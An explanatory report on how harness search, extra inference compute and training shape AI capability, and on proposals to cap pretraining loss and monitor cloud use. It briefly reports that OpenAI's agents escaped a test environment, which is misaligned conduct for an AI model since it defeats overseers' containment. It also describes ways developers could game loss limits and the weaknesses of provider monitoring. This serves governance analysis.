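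Comparing a harness search with repeated attempts on an equal budget is slightly unfair to the search. A company pays for the search once and can use the result for thousands of jobs, whereas it pays for repeated attempts on every job. A search could therefore do worse on an equal budget and still be the better investment. Wang and colleagues tested this by searching with 45 of the tasks, using 10 more to choose the best harness, and trying it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the search, so in this case there was no improvement to reuse.

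Both Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found large gains on tasks that their searches had not used. Those tasks closely resembled the search tasks, and in Yang and colleagues' budget example they came from the same templates. This is a serious weakness in a test of general ability, but it matters much less to a company that handles the same kind of request every week, because the company wants a harness that fits its own procedures.

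### Whether a harness adds ability or reveals it

Suppose a better harness raises a model's score from 40% to 60%. The model may now solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may more reliably solve problems it already could. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first possibility expansion and the second elicitation. To tell them apart, the researchers gave agents up to 128 attempts at every task and counted how many tasks the agent solved at least once. This measure is usually called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts, so an ordinary score is pass@1.

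If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a new harness raises the agent's success rate on a task from 5% to 50%, its score for one attempt rises by 45 points. But with 64 attempts the agent already had a 96% chance of at least one success in the old harness, so the new harness adds less than 4 points to its score for 64 attempts (pass@64). If the agent had no chance of solving the task in the old harness but could solve it in the new one, both scores would rise.

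LawBench, in which the agent has to name the criminal charges that fit a case, gave a clear example of elicitation. On one attempt, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised harness beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B with an ordinary harness by 16 points. By the eleventh attempt the larger model was ahead, and after 64 it had solved 60% of the tasks and the smaller model 56%. With the new harness, the smaller model solved seven tasks it had never solved before but no longer solved four that it used to. Most of its improvement on one attempt came from tasks it could already solve given enough attempts.

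In one experiment on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, optimising the harness raised Qwen3-8B's score on hard questions with one attempt but reduced the number it solved with 128 attempts. This experiment relaxed the usual limits on what each attempt could use. In the main experiment, which kept those limits, the number of hard questions solved stayed level or rose slightly. Repeating the harness search with more hard questions made success more frequent, but the agent still solved no more of them.

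Other results look more like expansion. On a HotpotQA question about who produced the film *Blow Out*, the agent in the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the page it needed in 128 attempts. In the optimised harness, it searched for the right name, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, optimised harnesses raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%. The agent can look up information in these tasks, so a better way of searching can let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

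The model could presumably have answered the *Blow Out* question all along if someone had handed it the page, but the system of model and harness could not until the harness changed. A rule about models might reasonably treat this as revealing an ability the model already had. Someone worried about what users can do with the system would count it as a new ability.

Greater reliability can also produce new abilities when a job has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. A harness that only makes familiar steps more reliable could therefore make long jobs practical for the first time. Greater reliability matters less to an attacker who can try thousands of times and only needs to succeed once.

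### Converting a gain into training compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same benefit. They surveyed techniques such as prompting methods, tools and scaffolds (an older name for harnesses), and estimated that most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmarks, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The models they studied are long out of date, but the unit is still useful.

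Suppose two models run in the same harness, and the larger took *R* times as much training compute and scores *S* points higher. If a new harness adds *H* points to the smaller model's score, the compute-equivalent gain is *R*^(*H*/*S*), assuming scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

The HotpotQA results can be used to estimate each harness's compute-equivalent gain. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, so training it would have taken about four times the compute if both models trained on the same amount of text. On hard questions with 128 attempts, the larger model solved 78.05% and the smaller one 70.73%, a gap of 7.32 points. One optimised harness added nothing to the smaller model's score, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, which means no gain. The other added 2.44 points, a third of the gap, so its gain is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. But on all the questions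 together, with one attempt per question, both harnesses took the smaller model past the larger one, which puts their gains above 4.

The same harness can be worth more than a fourfold increase in training compute or almost nothing, depending on the questions and the number of attempts. The figure of 1.6 is also very rough. The percentages suggest there were only about 41 hard questions, so the gap between the two models would be just three questions. An estimate of effective compute that includes harness progress would have to specify which tasks the conversion applies to.

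### Greenblatt's doubts about software engineering

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2025 that scaffolding had so far added extremely little to general-purpose autonomous software engineering. He made an exception for narrower jobs, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He thought scaffolds could in principle do more, but guessed they would matter little in practice until AI systems were writing large numbers of them on their own. He reasoned that a developer could get much or all of the benefit by giving a model a few general tools and a lot of reinforcement learning.

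One reply pointed to research agents. The search company Perplexity partly reproduced OpenAI's Deep Research in about two weeks. Its version scored about 21% on a very hard test of expert knowledge, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's. Two weeks was too short for much model training, so the scaffold probably accounted for a good deal of the result. Greenblatt repeated that his claim was only about software engineering.

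For strong models, the 2026 results mostly support Greenblatt. Lin and colleagues found that the best automated revisions raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.6 points, from 74.2%. Ding and colleagues found no gain on the same benchmark for the later Opus 4.8. Wang and colleagues' flat result on fresh Terminal-Bench tasks also supports his view. They note that a basic prompt and a tool for running commands are enough for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks that models can solve, and that developers may already have trained their models for such tasks. This is close to Greenblatt's own explanation.

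AI systems can now write scaffolds on their own, so one of his conditions for a change has been at least partly met. This ability has not yet produced large gains for strong models on these software tests. But the searches were short (Wang and colleagues ran only five rounds), and benchmark tasks are much smaller than many real projects. On a project that lasts days, an agent's memory and its ability to recover from mistakes probably matter more, and both depend heavily on the harness.

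His claim doesn't hold for weaker models. In the same SWE-bench experiment, a harness search raised Qwen3-235B's score from 20.7% to 40.0%.

### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

Lin and colleagues' results for six models on SWE-bench Verified show the pattern. Each gain is the largest that the model got from any of three editing models, so the figures somewhat overstate the typical gain.

| Model | Score in original harness | Gain from harness search |
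|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 points |

The weakest model gained little because it often failed to use what the harness provided. On SkillsBench, a second benchmark with written skills for many kinds of work, Qwen3-32B opened a skill file in only 25% of its attempts, and when it did, it followed the instructions 14% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.6 were 96% and 76%. Yang and colleagues' weakest model, Ministral-3-8b, similarly scored zero on two of the seven office tasks both before and after the search.

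On SkillsBench, Haiku 4.5 started at 5.8% and gained 15.1 points, while Opus 4.6 started at 25.6% and gained only 5.8 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they already solve most of the tasks, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Opus still had plenty of room to improve.

Strong models can still gain a lot from a better harness on tasks that are hard and unfamiliar to them. Wang and colleagues also tested ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing, and let the agent revise its own harness during each game. Compared with a fixed harness and the same number of actions, this raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and raised the score of GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote small tools, including one that compared successive frames of the game. On five longer strategy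 and simulation games from another benchmark, Opus 4.8 improved by 13% and the older GPT-5.4 by 8.5%. Because the agents adapted to each game separately, these results don't show that the new harnesses would help with anything else.

This room for improvement may not last long. Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a hand-built harness whose developers report perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0.

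On any one kind of task, harness gains seem to be largest when a model is good enough to follow the guidance but still fails often. As models improve, the gains shrink on tasks they master and become possible on harder ones. If developers stopped releasing new models, harness gains would probably continue for a while and then slow. Yang and colleagues chose their $20 limit because early trials had stopped improving by that point, but those trials covered only single tasks and one search method. Nobody has measured how long people could keep finding new tasks on which a frozen model had room to improve.

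### Training the gains into the model

The second half of Ye and colleagues' work shows how training a model can replace a specialised harness. The small model they used, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 23.3% on the three kinds of work in the minimal harness and 41.7% in the specialised ones. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol correct the small model's actions in the minimal harness, using the specialised harness as a guide. After they trained the small model on the corrected records, it averaged 44.3% without the specialised harness. It also used 27% to 87% less input text per task, because it no longer had to read long instructions.

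Ordinary distillation from GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model that supplied the corrections, did not produce the same gain. When the researchers trained the small model directly on GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the chemistry task, its score stayed at 12%. Training on the corrected records raised it to 30%. The small model scored higher, at 38%, with the chemistry harness attached, probably because some of the harness's value lay in factual knowledge and in software for checking molecules. Habits such as inspecting a file before editing it were easier to train in.

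Ye and colleagues trained the model on only 1,269 records, in two passes. A cap on large training runs would not affect work on that scale.

Harness changes and weight training can also make each other more effective. WHALE, a method from Kim, Lee and colleagues, trains the weights a little, searches for a harness that suits the changed model, and repeats. In mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter model scored only 0.42% with harness search alone, because it nearly always ran out of space before giving an answer. Training alone reached 15.42%, and one long round of training followed by one long harness search reached 15.63%. Alternating in short phases reached 24.79%. They reported each method's best test score from the whole run, which inflates all the scores, and used only very small models, but a little training still made harness search useful where it had achieved almost nothing before.

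This matters for pauses that stop training but allow other work, as OpenAI's did in July. Engineers can use such a pause to improve harnesses and collect records of successful work. When training resumes, they can train the model on those records to build the improvements into its weights, so some of the delayed progress could arrive soon afterwards.

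## Giving an unchanged model more computing time

A company can also leave both the model and its harness unchanged and let the system work for longer. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how much this helps by repeating its tests with different limits on the number of tokens a model could use on each task. On its cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models handle jobs that take a skilled human about 14 hours, up from about 2, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

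### The Institute's tests

For the main experiment in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Every model worked in the same simple harness, which summarised earlier work when the context grew too long. The models could keep submitting new answers until they ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five without.

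| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in this study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench: command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
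| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because testers already allow millions of tokens on them. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a 600-fold increase in tokens barely changed performance. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

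The scores are somewhat generous, because a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model had no way to identify it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

AISI also had results from 71 short hacking exercises, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Agents solved about 8% of these only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI uses such results to estimate a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The 14-hour estimate is partly extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, as AISI notes elsewhere.

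Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double about every 2.9 months.

The clearest case is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could complete it.

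AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in this kind of exercise among seven models released up to February 2026. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, which go up to 100 million tokens, two of five models did level off. These were Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, which seems to have lacked the necessary skills, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the newest, which was already completing most of the steps.

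### Why a fixed budget hides ability on long tasks

AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any AI agent had used to solve it, across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. Tasks that take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though individual tasks varied a lot.

Suppose a model uses 500,000 tokens for each hour a task would take a person. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, it can finish five-hour tasks but will fail every longer one, however capable it is. The limit doesn't affect an older model that can't do the longer tasks anyway. A low limit therefore narrows the measured gap between old and new models, which would explain why progress looked slower with the lower limit.

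A time limit can distort comparisons between harnesses in the same way. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gave agents up to 32 times the usual time on Terminal-Bench and found that most of the difference between harnesses disappeared. Some harnesses may therefore score higher because they work faster, in which case a user could get similar results from a slower harness by waiting.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

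Extra inference compute can go into one longer attempt or several fresh ones. If each fresh attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@*k*, is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.5 and two attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25, or 75%. With *p* = 0.1 and 20 attempts, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The number of attempts needed rises quickly as *p* falls. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 attempts when *p* is 0.1 and 299 when it is 0.01.

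Real attempts are rarely independent in this sense, because some tasks are much harder than others. Imagine a model that always solves half the tasks in a set and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 75% after two attempts, but the true figure stays at 50% however many attempts the model makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, solves the average problem in a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. The formula predicts that it will solve 96% of the problems within ten tries, but the rates measured on each problem imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model gave limited help, because the two models mostly got stuck on the same problems.

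Someone also has to pick out the right answer. Suppose *p* is 0.1, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Out of 100 attempts, the checker will accept on average the 10 right answers and 9 of the 90 wrong ones. If the system submits one of the accepted answers at random, it will be right about 53% of the time, and further attempts can't raise that figure. By Iyengar's formula, 20 attempts with this checker give a 52% chance of submitting a right answer, compared with 88% for a perfect checker.

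Using more checkers may not fix this. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts it takes to get an answer past an imperfect checker, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Repeated attempts therefore work best when success is easy to recognise, as in hacking, where the attacker usually finds out at once whether a break-in has worked.

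### One long attempt or many short ones

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, apparently because they make better use of a long run.

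Even so, long runs eventually become inefficient. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. The agents kept finding better solutions. Some at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but all four eventually fell below that rate. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones. The size of the advantage implies that three sessions would beat one about 82% of the time.

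How an agent uses its tokens also matters. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks with budgets of 5,000 tokens. The model solved 73% of the tasks by reasoning longer, 78% by choosing among separate attempts, and 93% by revising its code after feedback.

### Running a smaller model for longer

Extra inference compute can partly replace training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the same score, or 14 times as many. The paper puts the ratio at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts don't support that. The difference in inference compute is probably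 less than 14 times, because smaller models usually use less compute per token. The comparison is rough because it relies on estimates of training compute and mixes models built with different methods.

Some individual models have also caught up with stronger ones in this way. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, performed as well as OpenAI's much larger reasoning model o3-mini by repeatedly combining several candidate solutions into better ones. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

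A developer facing a cap on training compute could plan for this trade. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of text it learns from, so a smaller model can train on more text with the same compute. The smaller model also needs less compute for each attempt at a task, so it can make more attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that developers who expect to use repeated attempts should train much smaller models for much longer than the standard formula implies. They tested this only on models with fewer than a billion parameters, and on simple tasks.

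The trade has limits, though. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period, although that number has generally risen over time. The analysis did not cover repeated attempts. Extra tokens can also help a small model less than a large one on hard tasks. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together in 2025, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, where agents deal with customers.

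Some tasks remain beyond a model however much inference compute it uses, and Epoch AI notes that further reinforcement learning has made some of these tasks possible. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Part of that fall comes from newly trained models. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and only 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. If training halted, better chips and more efficient software for running models could still cut costs, but savings from new models would stop.

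### What limits on chips could reach

Unlike a skill file, extra running time needs chips every time someone uses it. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he expects this to soften the initial impact of powerful new systems, since the first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers do.

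A limit on data centres would therefore restrict how many tasks could get a large token budget, but it would hardly affect any single task. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the 30 million tokens needed for The Last Ones would cost $60. An attacker with one target could easily pay that. A company giving the same budget to a million tasks would need $60 million of computing, which would be much harder to get under a tight limit on chips.

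Ord also thinks the shift makes control harder in some ways. Training a large model works best with the chips in one place, but a company can spread inference over many smaller sites. Governments that watch only the largest data centres could miss these sites, and Ord expects export controls and checks on cloud customers to become less effective. Stolen model weights would be worth less to a thief who wanted to run a large business, because the thief would still have to pay for inference, but they could be enough for someone who needed good answers to a few questions about weapons.

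Training-compute thresholds also become less reliable. Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference compute. The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data make such a large jump doubtful for most tasks, and Ord also acknowledges such plateaus. He would keep the thresholds because the most capable systems will probably still need a lot of training, but he wants regulators to test models with large inference budgets.

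Ord is more worried about inference compute that feeds back into training. A developer could run a model for longer to get better answers, train the model to produce those answers directly, and repeat the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go this way, and within 36 hours it surpassed the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. When Ord wrote, in October 2025, no laboratory had publicly shown that the full cycle worked for language models. If it did, a company could make rapid progress internally without releasing anything for outsiders to test.

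### Monitoring by cloud providers

Many users rent chips from cloud providers, which gives the providers a chance to notice dangerous work. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discuss how a provider could verify who its customers are, scan what they do with the models, or look for unusual patterns in how much computing they use.

Critics argue that identity checks conflict with privacy rules, and a provider can verify a customer's name without learning what the customer is doing. Scanning content is easiest when the provider runs the model, because software can then keep only the records that a classifier flags as likely misuse. When a customer rents bare hardware or handles confidential data, scanning without exposing private information might need technical advances. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale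 would be legally and commercially viable.

Usage patterns reveal less about the content of customers' work, but they are hard to interpret. A search for software flaws may use a huge number of tokens, whether a criminal or the software's owner runs it. Suppose 100 of a provider's million customers are misusing its service, and an alarm catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent customers and 90 guilty ones. Goemans and colleagues think combining methods would work better. A provider might examine a customer's records only if a classifier and a jump in computing use both raised suspicion, and the customer had no verified reason for the work.

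These methods are designed to catch misuse. To slow AI development, a provider would have to distinguish an AI company's research agents from its customers' ordinary coding agents, which may send very similar requests. A rule that reserved computing power for customers would require the same distinction. Cloud monitoring also doesn't cover people who run published models on their own chips, and a model the size of Qwen3-4B fits on a home computer.

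## OpenAI's proposal to cap pretraining loss

Better harnesses and longer running times make a finished model more capable. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on the base models that finished models are built on, which are the text predictors that pretraining produces. The limits would cap how well a base model predicts text, regardless of how much computing power went into training it. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that such limits would miss much of what makes models capable.

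### How to calculate loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

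loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability that the model gave the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to three successive tokens. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average, 1.46, is the loss, and the perplexity is 4.3. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens each time. A better model might assign the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, for a loss of 1.01 and a perplexity of 2.75.

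Pretraining loss is averaged over tokens, so it depends on how a model divides text into them. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 30 for each model. If one model splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their losses are 1.2 and 1.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.3 for both. Companies that want to compare their models therefore need to use the same test text and correct for differences in how the models divide it.

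### The figures OpenAI released

Jakub Pachocki made the proposal on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor. This is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor, because a program can use a model's predictions to store likely text in fewer bits. He thinks most other techniques harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. He argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

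He also published OpenAI's loss scores for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November.

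Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss happened within a year. GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the data. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other fits put the speed-up at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

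OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or almost a year and a half at the older one. If companies wanted to set a limit at the edge of Pachocki's window, they might have only weeks to agree on it.

Some people doubt that the newer rate is real or that it will last. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, since recent models train more on code and OpenAI tests them on code. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is also small. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, on much more computing power. In that case, the steep fall is partly OpenAI catching up.

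### The limits, and what the companies would have to show

Kaplan (2026) summarises the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Kaplan's page includes Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports them in detail in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to the article, Pachocki values loss because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. And a company can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which matters if that stage is dangerous, as it was when OpenAI's agents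 escaped from a test environment in July.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made the idea part of a broader proposal. In their statement, OpenAI asks for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says that passing each successive capability threshold should require demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The suggested measure is perplexity.

Neither principle contains a number, names a safeguard or appoints anyone to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A loss of 0.70 also doesn't correspond to any known multiple of human ability, so someone applying the principle would have to decide how far ahead of people a model with that score is. Pachocki made his observation about mathematics after the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky,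 an early writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph.

### Why limit loss instead of training compute

A limit on training compute does not account for algorithmic progress. Suppose that a training run of 10^26 FLOP reaches a certain loss today, and that better methods double training efficiency every year. In two years, a company limited to 10^26 FLOP could train a model that would take 4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, and its loss would be lower. A limit set at today's loss would instead make the company stop at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

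A loss limit restricts effective compute, which is the product of compute and efficiency, while a compute limit restricts only the first factor. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains.

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. 机器之心 adds that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. Kaplan thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. It would still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement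 learning.

A loss limit doesn't stop researchers from developing better methods on small models, whose loss is too high to come near any limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, lists this among the problems that Anthropic raises. If efficiency rose fourfold while a company waited at the limit, its next large run could use the whole improvement at once. In the meantime, models at the limit would become cheaper to train, so more companies could afford one.

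### What the loss of a base model leaves out

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. He supports this by comparing loss with a capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the best-known index of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes its method. A statistical model estimates a single ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that an AI model does well on benchmarks whose difficulty is below its ability. The scores of two AI models can then be compared even if nobody has run both on all the same benchmarks. Anthropic uses its own version, with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones (see the background page *Epoch AI*).

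These figures are from Kaplan's page, as 机器之心 reports them. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different texts, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
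| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. This fits SemiAnalysis's account that all three models share one base model. Across the three Claude models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, the index rose by 10.5 points with no visible change in loss.

GPT-4.5 is the most awkward case for a loss limit, because a limit of 0.88 would have blocked it and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at ten times the scale of earlier models.

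The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither ECI nor METR's index showed a matching change. Three METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores when loss changes little. Since the tests behind both indexes let models use tokens flexibly, the two kinds of progress may have raised the scores at different times.

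Among the newest models, lower loss still goes with a higher index score. Anthropic's Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, and the later Fable 5.2 had 0.237 and 179.4. The company's best internal model had reached 0.225 and 186.3 by November. But the score did not rise in proportion to the fall in loss. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower, and the next model, Opus 5.5, gained 2.8 points with a fall of 0.005. A regulator who knew only a model's loss could not have estimated its score very precisely.

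Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside loss, so Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a limit on loss alone. That still leaves open what the other measurements should be and which of them should decide when a company stops.

### Making a model look worse than it is

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily raise their pretraining loss without harming the finished product. Developers usually want their models to score well, but they would have a reason to want a bad score if a good one meant having to stop.

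According to 机器之心, he lists several ways to do this. A company could change how it reduces the learning rate near the end of pretraining, or add a second training objective alongside text prediction. It could switch to a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train the model on the usual loss. Or it could let the format of the test text drift away from that of its training data. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because engineers who no longer get credit for a low loss will tend to make choices that leave it higher.

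In an extreme example from Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could be as capable as you like in other ways. A subtler change could be enough to comply with a limit on loss. Suppose a kind of token makes up 1% of the test text, and the model gives it a probability 150 times too low. The logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the average loss rises by 0.05, for example from 0.70 to 0.75. The company could then correct those probabilities in post-training.

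An outside evaluator with access to the weights could defeat the cruder tricks by training the model briefly on similar text before measuring its loss. This would be harder to do with a model built on an unfamiliar method.

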